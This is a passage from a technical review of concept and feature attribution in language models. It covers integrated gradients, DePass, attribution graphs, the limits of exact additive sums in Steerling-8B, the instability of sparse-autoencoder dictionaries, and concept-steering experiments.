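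Integrated gradients, which Ismail and colleagues used to link input words to concepts, can deal with this by averaging slopes along a path. Applied to features, the method raises all activations together from zero to their actual values and multiplies each activation by its average slope. With enough steps, these products add up to the difference between the logits at the two ends of the path. The logit at the starting point, including the effect of the reconstruction error if the analyst holds it fixed, is not attributed to any feature.

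The two methods also treat interactions differently. Suppose "quiet hotel" has an activation of 2, "the traveller wants quiet" has an activation of 3, and the model adds their product, 6, to the logit of "Harbour". Removing either feature lowers the logit by 6. Activation times gradient assigns 6 to each feature, which matches the effect of removing either one, but the contributions sum to 12. Integrated gradients assigns 3 to each, so the contributions sum to 6 but understate the effect of each removal. No two numbers can both match the removal effects and sum to 6, so an analyst has to choose which of these the contributions should do.

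Other variants change how the calculation handles the layers in between. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses relevance propagation, a form of gradient attribution with extra rules for how credit passes between layers. It carries attributions through the model's own MLPs, so the scores include effects that those MLPs pass on.

### A decomposed forward pass

DePass, the method of Hong and colleagues, splits a hidden state into parts, such as a concept direction and everything else, and carries each part separately through the remaining layers, without using slopes. It keeps the normalisation scales and the attention patterns, the weights that determine how much each position takes from the others, as they were in the normal run. With their patterns fixed, the attention heads only add and multiply, so they can process each part separately.

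An MLP neuron is more difficult because its output depends on all the parts together. DePass keeps the neuron's actual output and divides it among the parts. If f is the vector of the neuron's input weights and x_m is part m of the hidden state, that part receives the fraction

α_m = exp(f · x_m) / Σ_k exp(f · x_k)

The parts still add up to the model's real hidden state at every layer, and so to its real logit. But how the formula divides the output among them is a convention. For example, when one part pushes a neuron up by 2 and another pushes it down by 1, the formula assigns them 95% and 5% of the output, so the second part gets positive credit for an output that it reduced.

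Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is a heuristic and defend it by its results. In one test on factual questions, they removed the 10% of prompt tokens with the highest scores. The probability that Llama 2 7B gave to the right answer changed by 81% on average, compared with 59% when they divided each neuron's output linearly. This is good evidence that the scores identify important tokens, but many other divisions would also add up exactly.

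The experiment closest to concept attribution split the hidden states in layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B into a part that identified the language of the text and a part that held everything else. The researchers carried both parts to the output layer and looked at which tokens each promoted. For questions about the native language of the mathematician Thomas Joannes Stieltjes, the second part promoted words like "Dutch" and "Holland", whether the question was in English, French or German. The language part promoted tokens like "né" in French and "nicht" in German.

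DePass can also attribute a feature's activation to words in the prompt. In a text about climate change and urban planning, a feature for climate change had an activation of 7.5 at the word "environmental". DePass attributed 9.4 to the earlier word "climate" and negative amounts to several other words. Hong and colleagues give only a few such examples, which show how the method works with sparse autoencoders but not how reliable it is.

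A larger test used directions that distinguish true from false statements. The researchers gave models questions with false information, and removed the words that contributed most to the "untruthful" direction. For Llama 2 7B on one set of facts, accuracy rose from 10% to 43%, compared with 26% for an earlier method that chooses which words to remove based on their own hidden states. DePass did better in most comparisons across six models, but worse for both Qwen2 models on the TruthfulQA benchmark.

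### Attribution graphs

The methods so far give each feature one number for its effect on the output. An attribution graph also shows how features affect one another. Building one from sparse autoencoders is awkward because each feature is typically a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, as Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. Transcoders avoid this problem by imitating the whole MLP, so the path from one feature to the next no longer runs through the original neurons.

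Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the hidden state at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The imitation of the MLP output at layer ℓ is

ŷ⁽ˡ⁾ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} W_dec⁽ᵏ→ˡ⁾ a⁽ᵏ⁾

where a⁽ᵏ⁾ lists the activations of the features that read from layer k, and W_dec⁽ᵏ→ˡ⁾ holds the directions they write to layer ℓ. Replacing all the MLPs in this way gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model at Anthropic, the best version had the same top token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test left out prompts that the original got wrong or found very easy.

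A match on half the prompts isn't enough to explain a particular output, so the researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt. They add back the exact difference between each MLP's output and its imitation, and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation scales at their original values. The local model reproduces every logit, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that it matches the original model only on that prompt, because the corrections are specific to it.

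With everything else frozen, the effect of feature s on the input to a later feature t is just

A_{s→t} = a_s w_{s→t}

This has the same form as a contribution in Steerling-8B, an activation times a weight, but here the weight can vary with the prompt because part of the path from s to t may run through attention. The sum of these effects determines whether feature t becomes active and how strongly.

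The graph has a node for each active feature at each position, for each input token and for each likely output token. It also has error nodes for the corrections. Error nodes affect later nodes but have no inputs, so an explanation can't be traced back past them.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. To choose which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each connection and rescale the inputs to every node so that they sum to 1. They then add up the effects along all paths. If A now stands for the matrix of rescaled connections, the total influence is

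B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Suppose an output gets 60% of its input from feature P and 40% from feature Q, and Q gets half of its input from P. Then P's influence on the output is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. By default, the procedure keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, which leaves roughly a tenth of the nodes. Taking absolute values has the same drawback here as with shares of a logit, because a feature that suppressed the output can rank as high as one that promoted it.

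Researchers still have to read what is left. They usually group features with similar roles by hand, and the published diagrams show these groups. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates this step with language models, but its tests covered only 15 reference graphs, and its grouping doesn't account for how features connect.

### Tracing "Austin"

Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, using a transcoder with 30 million features. Given a prompt for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. Both paths lead to features that promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

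The researchers then changed the features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but left the group for saying a capital largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the group for saying a capital led to answers that weren't capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". They had fixed the groups and their labels before measuring any of these effects. The swap is the most convincing result because it changed the answer in the specific way the graph predicts.

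### How far the graphs can be trusted

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. So the Dallas example shows that the method can work, but not that it would work on any given output. Even in the published cases, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model computes.

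Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more systematically, removing each feature on 20 prompts and measuring how the features after it changed. The graphs' influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with these changes, where 1 would mean identical order. The scores also predicted effects on the output better than direct connections or activations alone did.

With attention frozen, an intervention provides little independent evidence for a direct connection. It is nearly certain to confirm the connection because it repeats the linear calculation used to find it. A stronger test is whether effects continue through a chain of several features, but the evidence for this is weaker. One layer after a change, the local replacement model and the original respond in broadly similar directions, but the differences grow substantially over later layers. In the case studies, the researchers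 often had to push features to negative values to change the output, and they usually chose the range of layers with the largest effect. Such experiments are much better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size.

A study of addition illustrates the difference. For 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to compute the last digit and the approximate size of the sum along separate paths. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had taken the last digit from 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for 9 should have changed the answer to 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

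Li found another source of error in graphs built from sparse autoencoders that keep only a fixed number of features active. In pairs of autoencoders for small Pythia models, setting one feature to zero changed which features were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. Standard graphs are calculated as if the same features stay active. For one pair, this gave a median error of 0.74, where predicting no change would score 1. Selecting the active features again after the predicted change reduced the error to 0.12.

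Surprisingly, the corrected graph was worse at predicting the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. The features that switched on or off implied a larger change in the hidden state than the model made, so some of the apparent change comes from the autoencoder's cutoff and not from the model. Li also found that moving a graph to an autoencoder trained from a different random start can lose much of the graph.

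The extra dictionary may not always be worth having. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders clearly outperformed neurons whose activations exceeded a threshold. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* compares graphs by replacement score, which measures how much of the influence on the output passes through features instead of error nodes. One family of transcoders beat a reduced set of neurons when 10 to 100 units were active, but another did not. A graph that uses all the neurons has no reconstruction error, though it is much larger and many of its units are hard to interpret.

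Errors can also hide the whole explanation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. The graph also leaves out inactive features by default, even when their inactivity explains the output. For example, a model may invent an answer because something switched off the features that represent being unable to answer.

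### Explaining attention

Attribution with frozen attention patterns doesn't explain why a model attended to one word and not another. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The original graph correctly traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model copied that word.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill this gap by splitting the attention score itself. Before the softmax, a head's score for a pair of positions is a product of their two hidden states, with a matrix of learned weights in between:

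score = h_qᵀ W_QK h_k

Here position q receives information and position k supplies it. Writing both hidden states as sums of features turns the score into a sum over pairs of features, plus terms for offsets and errors. For "Sally", important pairs matched features at the second "Aunt" with features marking "Sally" as the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed these name features from the score calculation in the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. They had to remove them in 3% to 10% of all heads, possibly because other heads compensate when a few stop attending.

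To keep track of individual heads, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders at every layer and used gradients between neighbouring layers. As a result, effects through MLPs are no longer linear, and the attributions may hold only very close to the original input. Tassis and Crovella (2026) don't use a replacement model. Their method, ACC++, uses a single run of the original model to look for low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend to a pair of tokens. It doesn't need a fitted dictionary, but someone still has to work out which concepts the signals represent.

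### Built-in and fitted sums compared

| Method | Exact | Approximated or held fixed | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept layer, as in Steerling-8B | Each concept's term in the logit | Nothing between the concepts and the logit; links from input words to concepts are estimates | The residual |
| Sparse autoencoder at the last layer | The sum of all terms, including the error | The normalisation scale, which would change if a feature were missing | Reconstruction error and constant offset |
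| Activation times gradient | The slope at the actual input | The effect of removing a feature | Curvature, interactions and reconstruction error |
| Integrated gradients over features | The total change along the path, given enough steps | The effect of removing one feature; credit for joint effects depends on the path | The logit at the starting point |
| DePass | The sum of the parts at every layer | Attention patterns and scales; the division of each neuron's output is a convention | Any part without a concept name |
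| Attribution graph with transcoders | The logits and the inputs to each feature, in the local replacement model | The MLPs' internal workings; attention patterns and scales | Error nodes and whatever pruning removes |

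## What an exact sum proves and what it leaves open

In the earlier example, concept 1 contributed 0.9 to token A's logit, and all the contributions added up to the logit exactly. Whether it follows that the logit was 0.9 higher because of concept 1 depends on what "because" means.

On the interventionist view of causation, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward developed, one variable causes another if changing the first, without interfering with the second in any other way, would change the second. Madsen and colleagues define effects in this way. They compare an ordinary run of the model with a run that includes an intervention, such as setting a concept's activation to zero:

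effect = ℓ_y (with the intervention) − ℓ_y (without it)

Measuring an effect requires comparing two runs, while a contribution comes from a single run. A contribution can be used to predict an effect, but the prediction can be wrong.

### Any set of directions gives an exact sum

Steerling-8B's residual is whatever the concepts leave over, so adding the concepts back to it gives h̄ = h for any set of directions. To see what this implies, suppose concept 1 had added the vector (0.45, 0.45) to the hidden state instead of (0.9, 0):

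| | Original vector | Contribution to token A | Altered vector | Contribution to token A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 | (0.9, 0) | 0.900 | (0.45, 0.45) | 0.675 |
| Concept 2 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.500 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.500 |
| Discovered concept | (0, 0.3) | 0.150 | (0, 0.3) | 0.150 |
| Residual | (0.8, 0.3) | 0.950 | (1.25, −0.15) | 1.175 |
| Total | (2, 1) | 2.500 | (2, 1) | 2.500 |

The logit is still 2.5, because the residual absorbs the change. Reversing concept 1's direction would make its contribution −0.9 and the residual 2.75, and the total would again be 2.5. Randomly shuffling the directions of all 33,732 known concepts would also leave the sum unchanged. An exact total shows that the software added correctly, but it is no evidence that the directions are right.

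The identity also means that, in an ordinary run, the output layer receives the same numbers it would receive without the concept layer. Training ties the predictions to the concepts, because the developers randomly dropped parts of the residual and so forced the model to rely more on k̂ + û. How well this worked has to be tested empirically, since the algebra can't settle it.

An exact sum means more in the December 2025 design without a residual, where the altered direction would lower token A's logit from 1.55 to 1.325.

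### Two ways to remove a concept

Setting concept 1's activation to zero lowers token A's logit by the predicted 0.9 if the residual stays at (0.8, 0.3). But if the program recalculates the residual after the edit, the residual becomes (1.7, 0.3), the output layer receives (2, 1), and the logit doesn't change.

Both procedures remove concept 1. Pearl distinguishes between a total effect, where every later variable responds to the change, and a direct effect, where the experimenter holds the other variables fixed. The model calculates the residual from the concepts, so the residual is a later variable. Taken literally, the total effect of concept 1's activation on the logit is zero, and the contribution is a direct effect. The contribution can still be useful, since an editing tool can hold the residual fixed, but predicting what an edit will do requires knowing which procedure the tool follows.

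Guide Labs' own steering method adds the concept's direction to the hidden state in several transformer layers, which can change the outputs of the attention blocks and MLPs after the first of these layers. This changes the hidden state that reaches the concept layer, so the original contribution no longer predicts the size of the effect.

### From one score to a choice

Concept 1 adds 0.9 to the logits of both token A and token B. If A and B were the only candidates, removing concept 1 would leave A's probability at 82%, because both logits would fall by the same amount. Removing concept 2 would lower it to 71%, even though concept 2 contributes less to A's logit than concept 1 does.

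Now add a token C with the output row (0, 1), which gets nothing from concept 1. Token A starts at 69%, and removing concept 1 lowers it to 56%, because A and B both lose ground to C. So concept 1 helps explain why the model preferred A to C, but not why it preferred A to B. The relevant number for a pair of tokens is the contribution to the difference:

φ_i(A) − φ_i(B) = k_i K_i · (W_A − W_B)

A more basic reason to use differences is that a concept's contribution to a single logit can change while the model's behavior stays the same. Adding the same vector to every row of the output layer shifts all the logits at a position by the same amount, so every probability stays the same on every prompt. For example, adding (−1, 0) turns A's row into (0, 0.5). Concept 1's contribution to A then falls from 0.9, the largest of any named concept, to zero, but its contribution to the difference between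 A and B doesn't change.

This affects Guide Labs' rankings for passages, which add up contributions to single logits. When there is no obvious rival token, one option is to subtract the concept's average contribution over the whole vocabulary, weighted by probability:

φ_i(y) − Σ_v p_v φ_i(v)

For small changes in the activation, this measures the effect on the logarithm of the token's probability. With A, B and C as candidates, concept 1 gets 0.14 and concept 2 gets 0.11. Their contributions to A's logit were 0.9 and 0.5, so most of concept 1's lead disappears, because it also raises a competitor's logit.

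### What made the concept active

The contribution formula starts from an activation and contains no information about what produced it. The hidden state determines all the activations and the residual, so a change in the text usually alters many terms at once.

Suppose the user deletes a sentence from the prompt, and the hidden state changes from (2, 1) to (1.5, 1.2). Concept 1's activation falls from 0.9 to 0.2, while the other concepts' activations don't change. Concept 1's contribution to A drops by 0.7, but the logit drops by only 0.4, from 2.5 to 2.1, because the residual contributes 0.3 more. Neither the original contribution of 0.9 nor the drop of 0.7 matches the effect of deleting the sentence.

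The order in which a diffusion model fills in the words matters too. If Steerling-8B has already written "because it is quiet" when it fills in the hotel's name, "quiet" may be active at the name because of those words. If the name came first, the activation must have another source, such as the prompt. The contribution could be the same in both cases, but only in the first could the written explanation have influenced which hotel the model named.

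### Guide Labs' five conditions

The best reply to these objections is that Guide Labs doesn't rest its case on the sum alone. Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable only if its training procedure produces models that meet five conditions:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variables take part in computing the logit |
| Agreement | The attribution predicts the effect of an intervention before anyone carries it out |
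| Validity | Training covered the kind of state that the intervention creates |
| Interpretation | The human description accurately describes what the variable encodes |
| Coverage | The variables account for at least a chosen fraction of the prediction, and the attribution reports the rest |

They group nativeness, agreement and validity as "causal faithfulness", and interpretation and coverage as "semantic faithfulness". Agreement has a precise form. If Δℓ is the measured change in the logit and Δ̂ℓ is the predicted one, then

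|Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ

for every intervention in a specified family, where ξ is the tolerance. They also describe inherent interpretability as a "targeted guarantee" for particular attribution questions and disclaim any account of every neuron or attention head. It is therefore no objection to their claim that the sum leaves the lower layers unexplained. Nor is the point about choices, since anyone can calculate differences from the same contributions.

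Agreement proves less than it seems to. Madsen and colleagues point out that an additive layer achieves it with a tolerance of zero. This is correct if the residual stays fixed, but it follows from the linear output layer, not from anything the model has learned. The altered concept 1 would also pass, because removing (0.45, 0.45) lowers the logit by exactly the predicted 0.675. If the program recalculates the residual, both versions fail. Agreement therefore depends on the choice of interventions and can't show that a direction is the right one.

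Validity is a more demanding condition. For edits to concepts, Madsen and colleagues require activations to stay within the range observed in the model. Setting one concept to zero easily meets this, since most concepts are inactive at any given position. But values that are normal individually can be abnormal in combination. If "quiet" is set to zero while the residual and dozens of related concepts still represent a text about quiet rooms, the output layer may receive a state unlike any in training. The logit will change by the predicted amount, but we may learn little from that change about how the model treats texts that aren't about quiet rooms.

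### How much of the prediction passes through concepts

Madsen and colleagues measure coverage with Concept Contribution:

(|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y|) / (|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y| + |ε · W_y|)

For token A, this comes to (1.4 + 0.15) / 2.5, or 0.62. Steerling-8B's average over predictions on text held back from training was 0.851 after pretraining, 0.876 after a second stage with more mathematics and code, and 0.893 after training to follow instructions. The second stage also raised the dropout rate for the residual from 10% to 30%, which put more pressure on the model to use its concepts.

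These scores are high, but they pool known and discovered concepts, so a score of 0.893 is possible whether the known concepts supply most of the prediction or very little of it. The difference matters to an auditor because the known concepts come with names, while someone has to work out after training what each discovered concept represents. Separate scores for the two groups would be more useful.

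Because it uses absolute values, Concept Contribution can also be high when the concepts have no net effect. Suppose the known concepts contribute +5 to a logit, the discovered concepts −5 and the residual +1. The two groups of concepts cancel out and the residual supplies the entire logit, yet Concept Contribution is 10/11, or about 0.91. The metric adds up the concepts within each group before taking the absolute value, so two strong but opposing concepts in the same group may add little to the score.

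The example is extreme, but there is some reason to worry that the groups overlap. The independence loss, which penalises overlap, fell from 1.907 to 1.546 in the second stage and then rose to 2.863 during instruction training. Overlap doesn't prove that the contributions cancel, but it makes it hard to interpret the accompanying rise in Concept Contribution, from 0.876 to 0.893, as progress.

The metric also depends on details that don't affect what the model writes. Adding (−1, 0) to every output row, as before, would raise token A's score from 0.62 to 0.70. Applying the formula to the difference between two logits would avoid this.

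The smaller model that Madsen and colleagues trained without a residual got a perfect score of 1.0 because there was nothing but concepts to count, even though it was the weaker language model. They describe the score as "true by construction, not a sign of a better decomposition". Scores below 1 also need caution, since the memory-saving way of storing discovered concepts lowered the score without harming language ability.

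Guide Labs has better evidence from an intervention on Steerling-8B. Removing the residual from the trained model had only a small effect on several standard benchmarks, which supports the claim that k̂ + û carries most of what the model needs for those tasks. Guide Labs also argues from the Concept Contribution score that editing concepts will change what the model does. This is reasonable for the concepts as a whole, but it doesn't follow for any particular concept, which may be one of 160 active at a position and may overlap with several others.

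### Many dictionaries for the same hidden states

Discovered concepts, like the features of a sparse autoencoder, have no labels to hold them in place. The training procedure has to choose one list of concepts among many that could describe the same hidden states. The three concepts in the earlier example add up to (1.2, 0.7). If activations can exceed 1, as they can in a sparse autoencoder, the same three directions can produce this vector in other ways:

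| Direction | Activation, original | Activation, alternative 1 | Activation, alternative 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.675 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.875 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Contribution of (0.6, 0.8) to token A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.875 |
| Contribution of all three to token A | 1.55 | 1.55 | 1.55 |

Preferring solutions with few active concepts rules out the original but doesn't decide between the alternatives, which have two active concepts each. In one, (0.6, 0.8) contributes more than half of the total, and in the other it contributes nothing. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Concept Component Analysis* that, for language models, sparsity can guarantee a unique answer under certain assumptions, but limited data and imperfect optimisation often violate them. Several sparse solutions may then fit equally well, and some may capture noise.

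Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much the choice of features depends on chance. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random initial weights. They paired up the features across the two autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if the directions for reading the hidden state and the directions for writing to it both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The autoencoders shared 30% of their features for Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, and 42% for the much smaller Pythia 160M, with about 32,000. Even across nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others.

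The features that appear in only one of the two autoencoders aren't all noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted fairly accurately when it would be active. Its closest match in the other autoencoder had a similarity of 0.10. An analyst using that other autoencoder would therefore have lacked a feature for this concept, and would have attributed its share of any logit to other features or to the error.

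This problem is worse with some methods than with others. Autoencoders that use ReLU with a penalty on total activation were more stable than those that keep a fixed number of features. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries had less of it. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that frequent features with clear meanings tend to be stable, and that broad groups of related features may be more consistent than single ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) similarly finds that separate training runs can recover the same subspaces without recovering the same features. A whole group's contribution may therefore be more reproducible than that of any member, just as the total of 1.55 in the table is the same for every split.

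Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a complete list of the features the model really uses. This seems right. Two dictionaries can differ and both be accurate, just as two maps can divide the same country into different regions. But if two dictionaries name different concepts as the main contributors to the same word, neither list can be presented as the only correct one.

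### Dictionaries with random parts

A dictionary could be one of many and still describe the model well. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, examined whether the usual tests would reveal a poor dictionary. They first made artificial 100-dimensional hidden states from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four types of autoencoder on these states, giving each the correct number of features and the correct sparsity.

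When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types reproduced about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost exclusively the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, the fourth type recovered 99.9%, while one of the others recovered 3 of the 3,200. A type can therefore reconstruct well and still miss nearly all of the features, although the right design can find them in a simple enough case.

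A second set of experiments used real hidden states, mainly from Gemma 2 2B. The researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose feature directions had to stay close to random starting values. The restricted versions did almost as well at producing features that a language model could describe (0.87 against 0.90) and at identifying topics and languages from single features (0.69 against 0.72). They also matched the ordinary ones in an editing test (0.73 against 0.72). In this test, the researchers moved feature values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris", to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing what it wrote about the language people speak there.

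These results are less damaging than they first appear. "Close to random" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which allows a direction to have a learned part up to three quarters as long as its random part. That leaves a lot of room for learning in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Learning the directions clearly helps, since making them completely random reduced the variance explained from 0.85 to 0.58 and the editing score from about 0.73 to about 0.6. Completely random directions still did surprisingly well, perhaps because the dictionary has 73,728 entries and the editing test trains a filter to pick the useful ones.

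Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how people evaluate autoencoders, not as a judgment of the method itself. In attribution, a convincing list of concept names next to a logit is therefore weak evidence, since a partly random dictionary could also have produced one.

### When several explanations pass every test

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a limit on what complete and linear attribution methods, such as integrated gradients, can determine. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the change in the output from a baseline, and linear if the attribution for a sum of two models is the sum of their attributions. With such a method, a feature can have the same attribution in two models that respond in opposite ways to small changes in that feature.

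If a score depends on one activation, and is 0 when the activation is 0 and 1 when the activation is 2, a complete method attributes 1 to the activation. But the score may be rising at 2, or it may have peaked earlier and now be falling. The attribution alone gives no better than a random guess about whether a slightly higher activation would raise or lower the score. This result doesn't apply to Steerling-8B's last step, which is linear and so can't switch from rising to falling, but it does apply to the estimated links from input words to concepts and to integrated gradients over features in earlier layers.

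*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that a ranking of closely correlated features can't be both faithful to each model and stable across equally accurate models, unless it leaves some pairs unranked. One model can rely on one feature and another model on the other, so faithful rankings would put the two in different orders. Concepts such as "hotels" and "tourist accommodation" will nearly always occur together, so there is little reason to expect two training runs to divide the credit between them in the same way. Reporting such concepts as a tie would be more honest than ranking them.

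Experiments inside the model don't necessarily single out one explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, meaning every part of the network that might do the job alone. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly, with an average of more than 500 consistent interpretations each.

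They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that carry out its steps. XOR can be computed in several ways, for example as "one or the other, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". To test a match, they gave the neurons for one step the values those neurons have on a different input, then checked whether the output changed as it should under the algorithm. Two different algorithms passed this test perfectly, and together they could be matched to neurons in 159 ways. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per layer to 910,000 in networks with five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of interpretations but didn't bring it down to one.

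Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that networks this small may not be a good guide to language models, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why. They found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Stricter criteria might also help, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

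Another reply is that an explanation needn't be unique to be useful. Physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. If an attribution is meant to predict what an edit will do, any decomposition that predicts correctly is good enough. This defence works well for debugging and control, but less well when someone wants to know which of two concepts a decision was based on, because two decompositions can predict the same changes in the output and still attribute the output to different concepts.

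Madsen and colleagues respond by fixing part of the explanation in advance. Every model trained with their recipe has the same list of known concepts, the same additive formula and the same mask token to represent missing information. This is an advantage over a fitted dictionary, whose concepts can change with each training run, and the labels give the known concepts' activations a definite target. But the recipe doesn't fix the directions, the contributions or any of the discovered concepts. Training the same design several times and comparing the contributions to the same outputs would show how much of an attribution comes from the recipe and how much from chance.

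## Removing and adding concepts inside the model

Setting a concept's activation to zero in Steerling-8B's concept layer, with the residual held fixed, only checks that the software added correctly. Experiments are more informative when they change something earlier in the model and let the later layers respond, or when they measure the effect on the text the model writes. Attributions don't give exact predictions for these experiments, and the results so far are mixed.

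### Injecting a concept

To steer Steerling-8B towards a concept, Madsen and colleagues scale its direction K_c to a length of 1, which gives e_c, and add a multiple of it to the hidden state at every masked position t:

h_t⁽ˡ⁾ ← h_t⁽ˡ⁾ + γe_c

They repeat this at every layer l from a chosen starting layer onwards. The strength γ differs between concepts, because some directions affect the logits more than others:

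γ = τ / max_y (e_c · W_y)

The denominator is the largest amount by which one unit of the direction can raise any token's logit. Since the target τ is the same for every concept, a concept with a denominator of 0.5 gets twice the strength of one with a denominator of 1.

The method uses the weights of the last layer to set the strength of the injection, but the injection happens in earlier layers. A contribution takes the activation as given, whereas an injection also tests whether the model turns the added vector into an activation. If the injection started 16 layers before the end and later computation did not respond to it, the running sum would end up with an extra 16γe_c. In practice, the attention blocks and MLPs take the altered hidden state as input and may amplify the change or counteract it. The generated text also influences later words, so once the model has written "tenant" and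 "lease", the next words will tend to be about housing law even if the injection stops.

An injected direction can also affect the output without activating its concept. In the earlier example, the hidden state was (2, 1). Adding one unit of an inactive concept with the direction (0.8, 0.6) changes it to (2.8, 1.6) and raises token A's logit from 2.5 to 3.6. (The example leaves out the normalisation after the last transformer layer.) If no activation changes, the whole addition goes into the residual, whose contribution to A rises from 0.95 to 2.05, while the concept's contribution stays at zero. A steered text can therefore be full of a concept that its attribution does not list.

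### Steering on 72 concepts

Madsen and colleagues tested steering on a late pretraining checkpoint, using 72 randomly chosen concepts. For each concept, the model continued a fixed prompt for 128 tokens. They compared steering with no intervention and with prompting, in which they put the concept's label and description before the prompt.

The judge was Mistral Small 3.1, a language model with 24 billion parameters. It read the concept's label and description and gave each continuation a concept score of 0 if the concept was absent, 1 if the evidence was weak or indirect, and 2 if the concept was clearly present. In a separate call it rated the quality of the writing from 0 (incoherent or very repetitive) to 2 (fluent and easy to read). The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two averages, 2 / (1/concept + 1/quality), so a method that does well on one scale and badly on the other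 gets a low combined score.

| Pretrained Steerling-8B | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |

Steering brought out the concept more strongly than prompting, but the writing was much worse, and prompting did better overall. Madsen and colleagues call the loss of quality substantial, which is true compared with prompting, but the unsteered text was not much better than the steered text. Much of prompting's advantage seems to come from the description giving the model something to write about.

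The combined score is also somewhat inflated because it is the harmonic mean of two averages. Suppose half of the texts scored 2 for concept and 0 for quality, and the other half scored 0 and 2. Both averages would be 1, and so would the combined score, even though no text was both readable and on topic. Taking the harmonic mean for each text and then averaging gives 0.843 for steering instead of 1.020.

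The most important result for attribution, which the table does not show, is that activation stayed near zero at every injection strength for roughly a third of the concepts, mostly less common ones. The model had a direction for each of these concepts, and the software could calculate what that direction would contribute to any token, but adding it to the hidden state did not activate the concept.

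Even so, the average concept score was above 1. If the unresponsive third of the concepts had no effect on the text, the others would have had to average about 1.6 out of 2. They may have, or some directions may have changed the text through the residual, as in the example above. Reporting concept scores separately for responsive and unresponsive concepts would settle this.

An earlier test had looked more encouraging. In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) steered Steerling-8B on 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. The average concept score rose from 0.015 to 0.783, and quality fell from 1.633 to 1.371. The combined score was 0.997, but the test did not compare steering with prompting. Nguyen attributes the results to the linear structure of the concept layer, which is supposed to allow interventions with "predictable effects". But the test measured how a judge rated finished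 texts. Neither this test nor the one on 72 concepts compared the size of a change with a prediction made beforehand.

### Teaching the model to respond

Madsen and colleagues attribute both the poor writing and the unresponsive concepts to pretraining, which never included injected concepts. Adding γK_c when the model is in use therefore produces a hidden state unlike those it was trained on.

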